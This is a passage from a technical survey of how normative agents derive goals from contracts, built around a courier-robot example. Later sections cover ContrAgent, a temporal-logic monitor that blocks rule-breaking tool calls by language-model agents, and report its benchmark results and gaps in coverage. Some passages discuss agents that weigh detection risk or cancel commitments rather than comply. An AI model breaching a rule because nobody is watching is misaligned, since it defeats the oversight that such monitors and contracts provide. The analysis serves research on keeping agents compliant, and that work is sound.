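
If the robot leaves between minute 6 and minute 15, it achieves the goal but will breach the contract. It can add a second necessary condition, "do not leave between minute 6 and minute 15", but it could still choose the wrong route. The strongest goal that the definition allows is to keep the whole contract, which is sufficient to avoid a breach but does not specify how the robot can do so.

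The formula expresses only a necessary condition, although the paper's description of an agent that finds a goal so that it satisfies its contract sounds like a sufficient one.

### Goals that qualify for the wrong reason

Since the definition uses the arrow of propositional logic, and a DCEC agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, many useless goals qualify:

| Time | Candidate goal | Why it qualifies |
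|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | "Leave or do not leave" | The goal cannot fail |
| Minute 0 | "The pharmacy is on the ground floor" | The robot already believes it |
| Minute 0 | "Leave by minute 18 or play music" | If this fails, the robot has not left by minute 18 |
| Minute 19 | "Play music" | The robot believes it will be late whatever it does |
| Minute 19 | "Do not play music" | The robot believes it will be late whatever it does |

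The first two goals are harmless because they give the robot nothing to do. The third is another case of Ross's paradox, and it is dangerous if the robot picks the easier alternative and treats the goal as achieved.

The cases at minute 19 are the most serious because once the robot is certain of a breach, every formula and its negation qualify as goals. The robot still has sensible things to do, such as leaving at once and preparing to notify the nurse, but the definition no longer distinguishes these actions from playing music.

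### What it means for the contract to be false

The formula ¬⋀c(a, t+δ) means that at least one formula in the contract is false. Whether that is a breach depends on how the designer wrote the clauses.

If the clauses are obligation formulae, as in DCEC, clause 1 states that the robot has a duty to deliver by minute 30. This formula stays true even if the robot is late, because a duty can be in force without being kept. It becomes false if the hospital removes the clause. A robot that applied the definition literally would therefore have a reason to stop the hospital from removing the clause, but no reason to deliver on time.

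Alternatively, the designer could write only what each clause requires, so that clause 1 becomes "the robot hands over the medicine by minute 30". A late delivery makes that formula false, as intended. But Γ includes the contract, so after a late delivery Γ contains both this formula and the fact that there was no handover by minute 30, which is a contradiction.

The difficulty arises because c(a, t+δ) is a subset of Γ(t+δ). A reasoner can always derive a formula from a set that contains it, so Γ(t+δ) ⊢ ⋀c(a, t+δ). Therefore, no consistent description of the world at t+δ can include a failure of the contract, however the designer writes the clauses.

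### Repairing the definition

One way to avoid the contradiction is to give each breach its own formula, Vᵢ, which means that the robot has breached clause i by time t+δ. The obligation formula then stays in Γ and remains true after the breach.

Another option is to store the norms in a separate set. Γ then holds only facts, and a program compares the facts with the norms to see which norms the agent has followed. This resembles how a person audits a contract, but it doesn't fit DCEC easily, because R₁₄ needs obligation formulae among the premises.

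Neither repair deals with the useless goals. For that, the definition needs further conditions on what the agent believes. With named breaches, g could count as a goal for clause i if:

- B(a, t, ¬g → Vᵢ). The agent believes that without g it will breach the clause.
- ¬B(a, t, Vᵢ). The agent does not already believe that it will breach the clause.
- ¬B(a, t, g). The agent does not already believe that g will hold.

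The last condition excludes "the pharmacy is on the ground floor" and every logical truth as goals. The agent should check this condition only when it adopts a goal. Otherwise, a robot that decides to leave, and so believes it will leave, would lose the goal of leaving.

At minute 19, the robot believes V₁, so nothing qualifies as a goal for clause 1. The robot can still avoid breaching clause 4, so "notify the nurse between minute 30 and minute 35" qualifies. Leaving at once does not qualify, because none of the four clauses requires a late delivery. With this definition, that gap in the contract is no longer hidden among thousands of spurious goals.

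The condition ¬B(a, t, Vᵢ) is fairly weak. A robot that has no idea whether the pharmacy door is locked satisfies it. A stricter condition would require the robot to believe that it can comply, and this robot would fail that condition until it had tried the door. The weaker condition seems better for a courier, since a robot that is unsure whether it can deliver should still try.

"Leave by minute 18 or play music" passes all these tests. To exclude it, the robot has to check its plan against the whole contract, not just against the goal.

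The definition also leaves δ without a quantifier. If the robot must believe that the breach will happen at one particular time, clause 3 gives no goal to a robot that knows its battery will run low but not when. Requiring only the belief that the breach will happen at some later time avoids this.

### The storm example

The paper's example of a storm shows where its agents' goals actually come from. The car's agent has checked the weather and found that a storm is coming. The remaining formulae concern the house's agent and a resident called j:

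| Formula | Content |
|---|---|
| f₅ | If there is a storm, the car's agent ought to tell the house's agent at the next moment |
| f₆ | If there is a storm, the house's agent ought to see to it that every kind of supply is in stock |
| f₇ | The house's agent knows that if j shops today or tomorrow, every kind of supply will be in stock |
| f₈ | The house's agent believes that if the car's agent recommends shopping, j will shop |
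| f₉ | The house's agent believes that if it asks the car's agent to recommend shopping, the car's agent will do so |

An agent on j's phone reports that j cannot shop tomorrow. The house's agent adopts this goal, where s ranges over kinds of supply:

∀s: quantity(s) > 0

It plans to ask the car's agent to recommend shopping, so that j stops at the shop on the way home. The goal is exactly what f₆ requires. Bringsjord and colleagues do not derive the goal from a belief that the contract will otherwise fail. They could derive it by detachment, using R₁₄.

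The paper prints only some of the formulae in Γ, and this derivation needs two more. The first is that the house's agent trusts the car's agent's report, since R₁₂ alone does not make the house's agent believe in the storm. The second is that the house's agent believes it is bound by f₆. The paper states such a belief for the car's duties but not for f₆.

The contract therefore leads to goals in two ways. Detachment gives the courier the goal "deliver by minute 30". That goal also passes the expected-breach test, because failing to do what a clause requires is a breach by definition. The test also accepts intermediate goals that aren't in any clause, such as "leave by minute 18". But it only checks candidate goals the agent already has, and there are infinitely many formulae to try. A sensible program would start with the goal from detachment and work backwards to what that goal requires.

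The plan in the storm example relies on formulae f₇, f₈ and f₉, which run in the opposite direction, from an action to its result. They show that j's shopping today would be enough to stock the house, but not that it is necessary. If a shop could deliver the supplies, "j shops today" would fail the expected-breach test, although it is the central step of the plan. Because the test finds necessary conditions, a planner is needed to find a sufficient action.

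### Danger states in contract monitoring

Programs that monitor business contracts also try to anticipate breaches, usually without representing anyone's beliefs. In *Electronic Business Contracts between Services*, Miles, Oren and colleagues classify each obligation by its current state. An achievement obligation begins in pre-achievement, when the agent has not yet reached the required result but still can, and ends in success, failure or cancellation. A designer can add substates to pre-achievement, such as "danger", when the result may soon become unachievable, and "likely success".

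Maintenance obligations also have a danger substate, which applies when the required condition may soon stop holding. Behaviour obligations create a new duty each time some event occurs, such as an aircraft needing service. Their substates include "imminent", which applies when the event is likely to occur soon.

The main example is a manufacturer that must service aircraft engines within a preferred time in at least 90% of cases:

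| State | Condition |
|---|---|
| Initial | Less than about 5% of services performed |
| Satisfactory | Over 5% performed, and less than 5% late |
| Danger | Between 5% and 10% late |
| Failed | More than 10% late |
| Succeeded | Contract period over, and less than 10% late |

It isn't clear whether the lateness percentages are of the services performed so far or of the total expected. Suppose the manufacturer expects 200 services and 12 of the first 100 are late. That is 12% of the services so far, which counts as failure, but only 6% of the expected total, which counts as danger. Miles and colleagues write that the state can move back and forth between satisfactory and danger. This fits a percentage of the services so far, because a percentage of a fixed total can't fall. But then the manufacturer could also recover from "failed" by performing the other 100 services on time, and a program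 should declare failure only when recovery is impossible.

As in the prototype by Meneguzzi and colleagues, an observer alerts a manager. In one pair of contracts, the observer counts suitable engines at an airport, and the manager brings in another if the number falls below a minimum. Miles and colleagues also suggest moving resources away from obligations that the agent is meeting easily. The 2018 definition has nothing comparable, because an agent that expects to comply gets no signal that it has spare capacity.

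These programs can respond while a breach is only possible, but someone has to choose the thresholds and responses beforehand, and Miles and colleagues leave "danger" to be defined for each application. A poor choice can cause a breach. Suppose the hospital sets an alarm for any robot still in the pharmacy at minute 13, and the manager responds by sending the robot out. The robot enters corridor C at minute 17 and breaches clause 2. If the manager had left it on the charger until minute 16, it would have kept the whole contract.

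### Negative expectations and preventive action

Sileno, Boer and van Engers, in *Commitments, Expectations, Affordances and Susceptibilities*, distinguish three attitudes an agent can have towards a statement: a positive expectation, a negative expectation, or no expectation. A robot that believes there is no porter in the corridor has a negative expectation, while a robot that has never considered the matter has none. They report that most of the agent programming languages they reviewed do not make this distinction.

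The architecture treats commitments in the same way, so a negative commitment is a commitment to avoid something. An affordance is an agent's ability to bring about a result by some action, and a negative affordance is its ability to prevent one. That result will happen if the agent does not act, so a negative affordance contains much of the same information as "¬g → breach". Unlike the 2018 formula, it also specifies the action that prevents the breach.

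The example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens without following them to his death. Before reaching them, he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells the crew to ignore his later orders, because he expects that he would otherwise go to the Sirens.

Sileno and colleagues use four rules to get from commitments to actions. They apply to the courier as follows:

| Rule | When it applies | Courier example |
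|---|---|---|
| Acquire | The agent wants something that does not yet hold and can bring it about | Take the medicine to the ward |
| Keep | The agent wants something that holds and can prevent its loss | Charge before taking the detour |
| Prevent | The agent wants to avoid something that does not hold and can prevent it | Stay on the charger until minute 16 |
| Cure | The agent wants to avoid something that already holds and can end it | Leave corridor C |

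The keep and prevent rules also block actions with unwanted side effects, so the robot would not take the detour on a 42% charge. Sileno and colleagues admit in a footnote that this is too simple, because if two commitments exclude each other, each blocks the action that the other needs and the agent does nothing. They suggest priorities as a remedy. Their paper only outlines an architecture, with a preliminary prototype under development.

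Duff and colleagues came closer to the 2018 definition in their work on maintenance goals. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2023) report in *Maintenance commitments* that Duff's agents predict the consequences of their actions. If an agent believes that a condition will become false unless it acts, it adopts a goal to prevent that. For the courier, the condition could be "the battery is at 20% or more" and the preventive goal "charge for two minutes before taking the detour". The condition is a statement about the world, not a norm, so it can become false without contradicting a set of clauses.

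### Rules linking commitments to goals

Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, set out rules that lead directly from a promise to goals. They write a social commitment as C(x, y, p, q), which means that debtor x promises creditor y the result q if condition p holds. The commitment is "conditional" until p holds and "detached" afterwards, and it later becomes satisfied, violated or terminated. A goal can be inactive, active, satisfied or failed, among other states.

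Two rules cover a debtor whose commitment has detached:

1. If the debtor's existing goals do not together imply q, it considers new goals that would complete the set.
2. If the set implies q but some of its goals are inactive, the debtor activates them.

Suppose the nurse's order obliges the robot to deliver both the medicine and a patient's chart, but the robot has a goal only for the medicine. Achieving that goal does not imply delivering both, so the first rule adds a goal for the chart. Adding "leave by minute 18" instead would not be enough, because leaving on time does not imply delivering anything. These rules require goals that are jointly sufficient, whereas the 2018 definition requires a single necessary goal.

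A goal that is sufficient to meet one clause can still breach another. "Deliver the medicine at minute 22 through the corridor" implies that the robot delivers by minute 30, but it breaches clause 2. A contradictory goal would count as sufficient for any obligation, because it implies everything. Telang and colleagues exclude contradictions by requiring the agent's goals to be mutually consistent. They also require its commitments to be consistent, but this would help prevent the corridor breach only if the designer had represented the ban. Their 2019 rules cover only achievement goals.

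A violated commitment causes no contradiction in this system, because "violated" is a label that the program attaches to the commitment. The program attaches it once the agent believes that the promised result can never come about. A courier in the pharmacy at minute 19 believes that it cannot deliver by minute 30, so it marks the commitment as violated eleven minutes before the deadline. The system has no separate state for an expected breach.

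This matters because another rule makes an agent drop goals that served only a violated commitment. A courier robot with that rule would stop trying to deliver at minute 19, although the patient still needs the medicine. The label is also permanent, so if the nurse extends the deadline, the robot needs a new commitment.

The rules are patterns that a designer can choose to include. One allows the debtor to cancel a detached commitment when no goal supports it. Telang and colleagues explain that an agent may be better off violating a commitment and accepting the sanction. When the nurse's order first arrives, the robot has no supporting goals, so it may adopt some or cancel. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes one way to settle such choices, a framework in which profiles such as "social", "rebellious" and "opportunistic" guide how an agent selects its goals.

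Telang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, agents following their rules reach a state in which goals and commitments match. For instance, an active goal goes with a live commitment, and a satisfied goal with a satisfied commitment. This guarantee is useful against wasted work, but it doesn't mean that agents keep their promises, because an agent can also make the two match by cancelling the commitment and dropping the goal.

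The 2023 paper adds commitments to maintain a condition, such as a green lawn or a running engine. Once such a commitment detaches, the debtor adopts goals to maintain the condition. If the condition lapses, the commitment moves to a state called "sustain", and the debtor adopts goals to restore the condition. The debtor violates the commitment only if a separate failure condition comes true or the debtor cancels during the lapse. For example, if the failure condition is that the grass dies, a gardener can let it turn brown for a week and then revive it without violating the commitment.

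This suits service contracts better than a strict duty, but it would change the meaning of the courier's clause 3. If the failure condition were "the battery is flat", a robot at 19% could recharge without violating the clause. The hospital's clause forbids any reading below 20%, so the robot has to act before the charge drops that far. Telang and colleagues mention such preventive goals but do not develop them.

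### When the agent is unsure

All these conditions treat belief as either present or absent. In another scenario from Bringsjord and colleagues, an agent in a house reads a carbon monoxide sensor at night and has to judge whether the reading is accurate and whether the family will come to harm before the fire service arrives. They note that both beliefs need a "likelihood factor", but the 2018 definition does not include one. μC, a smaller relative of DCEC, models uncertain beliefs.

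The obvious change is to require that "¬g → breach" be highly probable, but this brings back the trouble with the arrow. Suppose the robot cleans its camera before 95% of its trips and is late on 20% of the trips it makes with a dirty camera. The conditional "camera not cleaned → late" is false only when the robot skips the cleaning and arrives on time, so its probability is:

1 − (0.05 × 0.8) = 0.96

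The conditional is almost certain because the robot rarely skips the cleaning. A better measure is the difference that the goal makes, where V stands for a breach:

P(V if the robot does not achieve g) − P(V if it does)

If the robot is also late on 20% of trips with a clean camera, the difference is zero and cleaning does not help it meet the deadline. The difference is also zero for playing music at minute 19, since the robot will be late either way. The probabilities have to describe the effects of the robot's choice. If deliveries tend to be late on days when the lift alarm sounds, switching off the alarm will not make them arrive on time.

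Graded beliefs also let the robot allow for delays. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a trolley in the corridor holds it up for two minutes:

| Departure through the corridor | Arrival without a delay | Arrival with a delay | Chance of breaching clause 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 16 | 28 | 30 | 0% |
| Minute 17 | 29 | 31 | 30% |
| Minute 18 | 30 | 32 | 30% |

For a robot still on its charger at minute 12, the goal "leave by minute 16" removes a 30% risk of breach. The original definition rejects this goal because the robot does not believe outright that leaving at minute 17 leads to a breach.

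Someone still has to decide how much risk of breach justifies adopting a goal, and a limit for each clause does not limit the risk to the contract as a whole. If a contract has ten clauses, each with an independent 5% chance of breach, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A robot that ignores any clause with less than a 10% chance of breach would still do nothing.

The severity of each breach matters too. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) describes agents that score every plan, including plans that violate norms, by the goals it achieves and the norms it follows or breaks. They choose the plan with the highest total and do not derive goals from expected breaches. Such an agent can still compare its options at minute 19, when a breach of clause 1 is certain. But if the designer assigns value only to the four clauses,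 arriving at minute 31 scores no better than arriving at minute 50, so the designer has to assign value to the delivery itself.

Fagundes and colleagues built agents that compare the expected utility of obeying and violating a norm. According to *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, these agents consider the loss from a violation and the probability that somebody detects it. The chance of detection is different from the chance of a breach. A robot that enters an unwatched corridor at minute 15 is certain to breach clause 2 but unlikely to be caught. An agent that weighs only the sanction would treat this as a small risk, which the hospital presumably does not want.

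*Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Criado Pacheco, 2012) likewise addresses agents that deliberate about norms in uncertain environments, using a BDI architecture with graded attitudes.

### When the agent is wrong

A false belief can give the robot a goal it does not need or leave it without one it needs. Suppose its clock is five minutes fast. It waits until its clock shows minute 16, when the true time is minute 11. It is then in corridor C from minute 15 to minute 19, while its clock shows minutes 20 to 24. The robot breaches clause 2 but believes it has kept the whole contract. Its reasoning is valid, so a check of its logic would find no mistake.

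Requiring knowledge instead of belief would not fix this. In DCEC, whatever an agent knows is true, so a goal based on knowledge would be necessary for compliance. But the robot cannot tell from its own data whether its belief about the time is knowledge, so a confident robot with a faulty clock would act the same way.

A missing belief is just as harmful. A robot that has never learned how long its routes take does not believe that waiting until minute 19 leads to a breach. "Leave by minute 18" therefore does not qualify as a goal, and the robot can stay on its charger with no sign of trouble. Under a more cautious rule, the robot would adopt g unless it believed it could comply without g. But a robot with few beliefs would then adopt almost everything as a goal, including both playing music and not playing it. It would do better to first adopt the goal of finding out how long the routes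 take.

The systems that link commitments to goals mostly assume that these problems do not arise. Telang and colleagues state in their 2023 paper that their agents have sufficiently accurate sensors and consistent beliefs. In the system of Miles and colleagues, the parties name in the contract the observers they all trust, and an independent program uses the observers' reports to judge each clause. A camera in corridor C with its own clock would detect the courier at minute 15, but only after the breach had begun, unless the hospital also used the camera to correct the robot's clock.

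## Checking a goal and its plan against the contract

A robot with the goal "deliver by minute 30" can reach it in several ways, and some of them breach another clause of the contract. Bringsjord and colleagues define a plan and state when it satisfies a goal. Neither definition covers whether the plan complies with the contract, so that has to be checked separately.

### Consistent plans

In the 2018 definition, a plan made at time t consists of agents a₁, …, aₙ, actions α₁, …, αₙ and times t₁, …, tₙ, which are in chronological order and later than t. The plan is consistent if every step i meets two conditions:

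- can(aᵢ, αᵢ, tᵢ). The agent can perform the action at that time.
- happens(action(aᵢ, αᵢ), tᵢ) is consistent with Γ(t). Adding the action to the background set produces no contradiction.

A consistent plan satisfies a goal g if the background set and the planned actions together prove g:

Γ(t) ∪ {happens(action(a₁, α₁), t₁), …, happens(action(aₙ, αₙ), tₙ)} ⊢ g

The definition tests each action against Γ(t) separately, so it accepts some impossible plans. For example, if Γ includes the fact that the robot makes only one trip, "leave by the corridor at minute 3" and "leave by the detour at minute 4" are each consistent with Γ, but the two together are not. A plan that contains both still counts as consistent, and it satisfies every goal because anything follows from a contradiction. Adding all the actions to Γ at once and testing the whole set for consistency fixes this.

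The rules of DCEC cause a different problem because they imply that a robot carries out every duty it recognises. Γ therefore proves the delivery even without a plan, so an irrelevant plan such as "play music at minute 5" satisfies the goal of delivering by minute 30. A planner has to switch these rules off while it tests a plan, or use a smaller set that contains facts and physical laws but no obligations.

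### Three tests

F is that smaller set, and π stands for the formulae stating that the planned actions happen. Vᵢ still means that the robot breaches clause i, and ⊬ means "does not prove".

| Test | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | F ∪ π ⊢ g | The plan provably reaches the goal |
| Consistency with the contract | F ∪ π ⊬ V₁ ∨ V₂ ∨ V₃ ∨ V₄ | Nobody can prove from these facts that the plan breaches a clause |
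| Proven compliance | F ∪ π ⊢ ¬V₁ ∧ ¬V₂ ∧ ¬V₃ ∧ ¬V₄ | The plan provably breaches no clause |

The tests make sense only if F ∪ π is consistent. If it is, a plan proven to comply with the contract is also consistent with it.

If the robot adopted g because F proves that failing to achieve g would breach the contract, any plan that provably complies must also achieve g, so the achievement test is redundant. The test is still needed for goals that come from elsewhere, such as a nurse's request to bring a newspaper up with the medicine.

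### Five courier plans

Here are five plans for delivering by minute 30. In each, the robot charges until it leaves.

| Plan | In corridor C | Arrival | Battery on arrival | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor at minute 0 | Minutes 4 to 8 | Minute 12 | 30% | None |
| Detour at minute 0 | Never | Minute 25 | 17% | Clause 3 |
| Corridor at minute 10 | Minutes 14 to 18 | Minute 22 | 50% | Clause 2 |
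| Charge for 2 minutes, then detour | Never | Minute 27 | 21% | None |
| Corridor at minute 17 | Minutes 21 to 25 | Minute 29 | 64% | None |

All five plans pass the achievement test, but the detour at minute 0 and the corridor at minute 10 fail both contract tests. The other three pass both if F includes the event calculus assumption that only the listed events occur. Without that assumption, the robot could not prove that any plan complies, because somebody might block its way or unplug the charger.

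These results cover only the time up to the handover, but clause 3 has no end date. If the only charger is in the pharmacy, a robot that reaches the ward with 30% can keep clause 3 only by staying there, since even the corridor trip back would leave it with 18%. The robot that leaves at minute 17 can return by either route. A planner that accounted for the time after the handover might therefore prefer the minute-17 plan, although it leaves just one minute to spare.

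### When information is missing

The two contract tests agree in the table because the robot has all the figures. Suppose instead that its battery gauge is faulty and it knows only a range for its starting charge. The results for the detour at minute 0 then depend on the range:

| Charge at minute 0 | Charge on arrival | Consistent with the contract | Proven compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% to 60% | 20% to 35% | Yes | Yes |
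| 38% to 48% | 13% to 23% | Yes | No |
| 38% to 44% | 13% to 19% | No | No |

In the middle case, the robot can prove neither a breach nor compliance. If it requires only consistency with the contract, it may set off and drop below 20%. If it requires proof of compliance, it takes the corridor, which provably leaves it with at least 26%.

If a plan only has to be consistent with the contract, a robot with no information about its battery may accept a plan that breaches clause 3, because it can never prove the breach. If the robot must prove that a plan complies, it will stay in the pharmacy whenever the door might be locked, and is then certain to be late. It seems sensible to require proof for clauses 2 and 3, which the robot can keep by waiting on its charger, and to accept consistency for clause 1, which it can keep only by acting.

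Many programs avoid the choice by treating every fact they cannot derive as false. If nothing in F implies that the door is locked, the program treats it as unlocked. The two contract tests then agree again, but only because the program has assumed the missing facts.

### Searching for proofs with ShadowProver

Govindarajulu and colleagues wrote a program called ShadowProver to find proofs in DCEC. It alternates between ordinary first-order reasoning and the rules for belief, obligation and the other operators:

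1. Replace each formula that begins with such an operator by a new symbol with no internal structure. This step is called shadowing.
2. Pass the result to SNARK, an existing first-order prover.
3. If SNARK finds no proof, return to the original formulae, apply the rules for the operators and work out what follows within each agent's beliefs.
4. Add the new formulae and repeat. Stop when nothing new appears.

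Suppose the robot believes that it is late and that it ought to notify the nurse if it is late. The user asks for a proof that notifying her is one of its goals. In the first round, SNARK receives three unrelated symbols and cannot derive the third from the other two. The rule for goals then adds the desired formula to the premises, and the proof succeeds in the next round.

Shadowing also prevents the error about Moe and the knife, because SNARK cannot replace a name inside a symbol that has no internal structure.

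ShadowProver inherits the undecidability of first-order logic. A complete search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may never end if there is none. The published algorithm relies on the first-order prover to report failure whenever there is no proof, which no prover can always do, so in practice somebody has to set a time limit. Govindarajulu and colleagues report no timings and explain that no similar reasoner for DCEC exists for comparison.

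Consistency is a logically weaker test than proven compliance, but undecidability makes it harder to confirm. A program can confirm compliance by finding one proof, whereas to confirm consistency it has to establish that no proof of a breach exists, which no program can do in every case. If the search for a proof of compliance runs out of time, the robot rejects a plan that may have been fine, but if the search for a proof of a breach runs out of time, it may accept a plan that breaches the contract.

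A tentacular agent faces a similar difficulty because the 2018 definition requires it to prove that it has no plan of its own before it recruits anyone. Bringsjord and colleagues describe work towards an "embryonic" implementation but give no results.

With times in whole minutes and only two routes, a program can solve the courier's problem without such a powerful logic by trying every departure time. DCEC is worth using when the contract refers to what other agents believe, or to objects that nobody can list in advance.

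### Planning with norms in a finite model

*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, by Zohreh Shams and colleagues, describes a planner that uses a finite model. Each state lists the facts that are true, and all others count as false. An action has preconditions, effects and a duration. The preconditions must hold throughout the action, and the effects appear when it ends.

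Each norm in this system is an obligation or a prohibition, with an action that triggers it, an action it concerns, a deadline and a penalty. In the main example, an agent plans earthquake relief. For 3 time units after it detects a shock, it must not start building a shelter, and the penalty for doing so is 5. If the detection starts at time 3 and takes 1 unit, the ban runs from time 4 until time 7.

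The other norm in the example shows how easily an encoding can change a rule. The written rule requires the agent to stop water distribution for 2 time units after detecting poison, but the formal norm requires it only to start the action "stop water" within 2 time units. An agent could comply with the formal norm by stopping the water briefly and then turning it back on.

Durations raise a further question, because an action can overlap the start or end of a ban. Shams and colleagues offer two readings: the agent breaches a prohibition if it starts the forbidden action during the period, or only if it both starts and ends the action during it. Neither captures clause 2 if a designer treats crossing corridor C as a single four-minute action:

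| Departure | In corridor C | Breach if starting counts | Breach if starting and ending count | Actual breach of clause 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 5 | Minutes 9 to 13 | No | No | Yes |
| Minute 10 | Minutes 14 to 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minute 13 | Minutes 17 to 21 | Yes | No | Yes |

The clause forbids a state (being in the corridor), while the planner's norms forbid actions. A designer could get the right results by dividing the crossing into one-minute actions and counting the start of each one.

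Shams and colleagues implement the planner in answer set programming. The programmer describes the conditions a solution must meet, and a solver returns the solutions, each of which corresponds to a plan. Shams and colleagues prove that the implementation is sound and complete, so it returns all the plans and nothing else. They considered the event calculus but preferred answer set programming, partly because event calculus programs usually run in Prolog, where the order of the clauses can affect the outcome.

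The drawback is the number of possible plans. A planner that chose among three actions every minute for 30 minutes would have 3³⁰ sequences to consider, about 206 trillion. Solvers can discard many of these without checking each one, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

A plan in this system must achieve at least one goal, and breaches lower its score without disqualifying it. To use the planner for a strict compliance test, a designer would have to add a condition that rejects any plan with a breach. Shams and colleagues also assume that every deadline falls before the plan ends, so no norm is still pending at that point. Clause 3 violates this assumption because it never expires.

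### Choosing from a plan library

An agent with a library of ready-made plans does not have to build a plan from single actions. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, add norms to the belief-desire-intention model and call the resulting architecture ν-BDI (nu-BDI). The agent simulates each suitable plan before committing to it. After every simulated action, it updates its beliefs, activates any norms whose conditions have come true and removes those that have expired. It then checks the next action against the norms in force.

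Their example is a flood in area 1. The plan is to isolate the area, evacuate the people to another area and send in emergency services from a third. Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe. One norm forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area, and another requires the emergency services to come from area 2, 3 or 4. The agent has six options:

| Evacuate to | Send services from | Result |
|---|---|---|
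| Area 2 | Area 3 | Breaches the prohibition |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Breaches the prohibition |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Breaches the prohibition and does not meet the obligation |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Complies with both norms |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | Does not meet the obligation |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Does not meet the obligation |

The ban on evacuating to area 2 is not yet in force when the agent makes its choice, but the plan's first action activates it. A program that checked the plan only against the norms in force at the start would miss the breach.

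The evacuation to area 3 passes because the agent has no belief that area 3 is unsafe, although it has no belief that area 3 is safe either. ν-BDI therefore applies the consistency test to this prohibition. A cautious emergency service might want the stricter test.

Meneguzzi and colleagues count a plan as complying with a prohibition if the plan does not breach it, even if the prohibition outlasts the plan. By that standard, a courier that arrives with 21% complies with clause 3, even if it cannot get home. They also assume that actions always succeed. The agent updates its list of active norms once after each change of belief, so it doesn't have to rebuild the list for every plan. They describe the extra computation as very low compared with the rest of the agent's reasoning.

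An agent can miss a way to keep its contract if its library has no plan for it. Suppose the courier's library contains only "take the corridor now" and "take the detour now". At minute 8, the corridor plan breaches clause 2 and the detour arrives at minute 33. The robot could still keep the whole contract by waiting until minute 16, but no plan in its library includes waiting.

### Automata for finite traces

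A trace is a record of what happens at each step of a run. If a run is finite and the clauses contain no quantifiers, an automaton can check the trace in a single pass. The usual notation for such clauses is LTLf, a version of temporal logic for finite traces. Every LTLf formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it.

The automaton for clause 1 needs three states. It starts in "waiting", moves to "delivered" at the handover, and moves to "failed" if minute 30 passes without one. To check a plan, a simulator predicts the trace and feeds it to the automaton. Checking time grows in proportion to the length of the trace. Building the automaton can take much longer, because in the worst case the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

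### ContrAgent and language-model agents

Some agents are now language models that call tools, for instance to issue refunds or send emails. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) check such agents with LTLf formulae. Their system, ContrAgent, can check each proposed call before it runs or evaluate the trace of a finished session.

ContrAgent uses assume-guarantee contracts in the systems-engineering sense. For example, a contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. Assumptions and guarantees are both built from simple tests that a program can run on a tool call, such as whether the agent called a given tool or how many times it has called it.

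For each formula, an unfinished trace receives one of four verdicts. Take the rules "no refund before approval" and "after each refund, send a confirmation":

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | Every continuation satisfies the formula | Approval came before any refund |
| Currently satisfied | The formula holds if the session ends now, but could still fail | There has been no approval and no refund |
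| Currently violated | The formula fails if the session ends now, but could still be satisfied | The agent has issued a refund and not yet confirmed it |
| Permanently violated | Every continuation violates the formula | The agent issued a refund without approval |

ContrAgent combines the verdicts on the assumption and the guarantee to give the contract one of three values. The contract is idle if the assumption is permanently violated. It fails if the guarantee is permanently violated and the assumption is not. Otherwise it is active, which can mean that everything is in order or that a duty is still pending.

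By default, ContrAgent blocks a call that would permanently violate a guarantee and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try something else. For example, if the refund limit is $42 and the agent proposes $50, the refund does not run. At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any pending duties and counts those still unmet as failures. To save time, it rewrites each formula after every step instead of building the full automata. This method never reports a false violation, but it can report a real one late.

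The verdicts do not depend on what the agent can physically do, so a courier still on its charger at minute 19 gets "currently violated" for clause 1, as it has since minute 0. Blocking calls cannot enforce the deadline, because there is no call to reject when minute 30 passes.

Checking one step at a time can cause a breach. Suppose the courier takes the detour at minute 0 and a monitor checks each minute of travel. Every step passes until minute 22, when the battery reads 20%. The monitor blocks the next step, and the courier stops three minutes from the ward with the medicine still on board. It has kept clause 3 but will breach clause 1. A check of the whole plan at minute 0 would have shown that two minutes of charging avoids both breaches.

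*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a stricter check on single steps, in which each action runs only after a program verifies a formal proof that the action respects the contract.

### How well ContrAgent worked

Xiao and colleagues evaluated ContrAgent on four benchmarks. Xiao and Liu are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent, so independent replication would be valuable.

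SOPBench was the only live test. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service domains, some of which the written procedure permitted and some of which it forbade. Averages over the domains were:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
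| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

ContrAgent's advantage was larger with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With this model, the prompted agent blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent blocked 98%, although ContrAgent completed fewer permitted tasks (68%). ContrAgent also did better on long procedures, where the prompted agent completed 18% of permitted tasks when there were ten or more constraints.

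The same rules did worse in a replay of recorded runs, where they caught 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe runs from various models and only 54.7% of the 95 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test. Xiao and colleagues found that almost all of this gap came from incomplete rules rather than misread traces.

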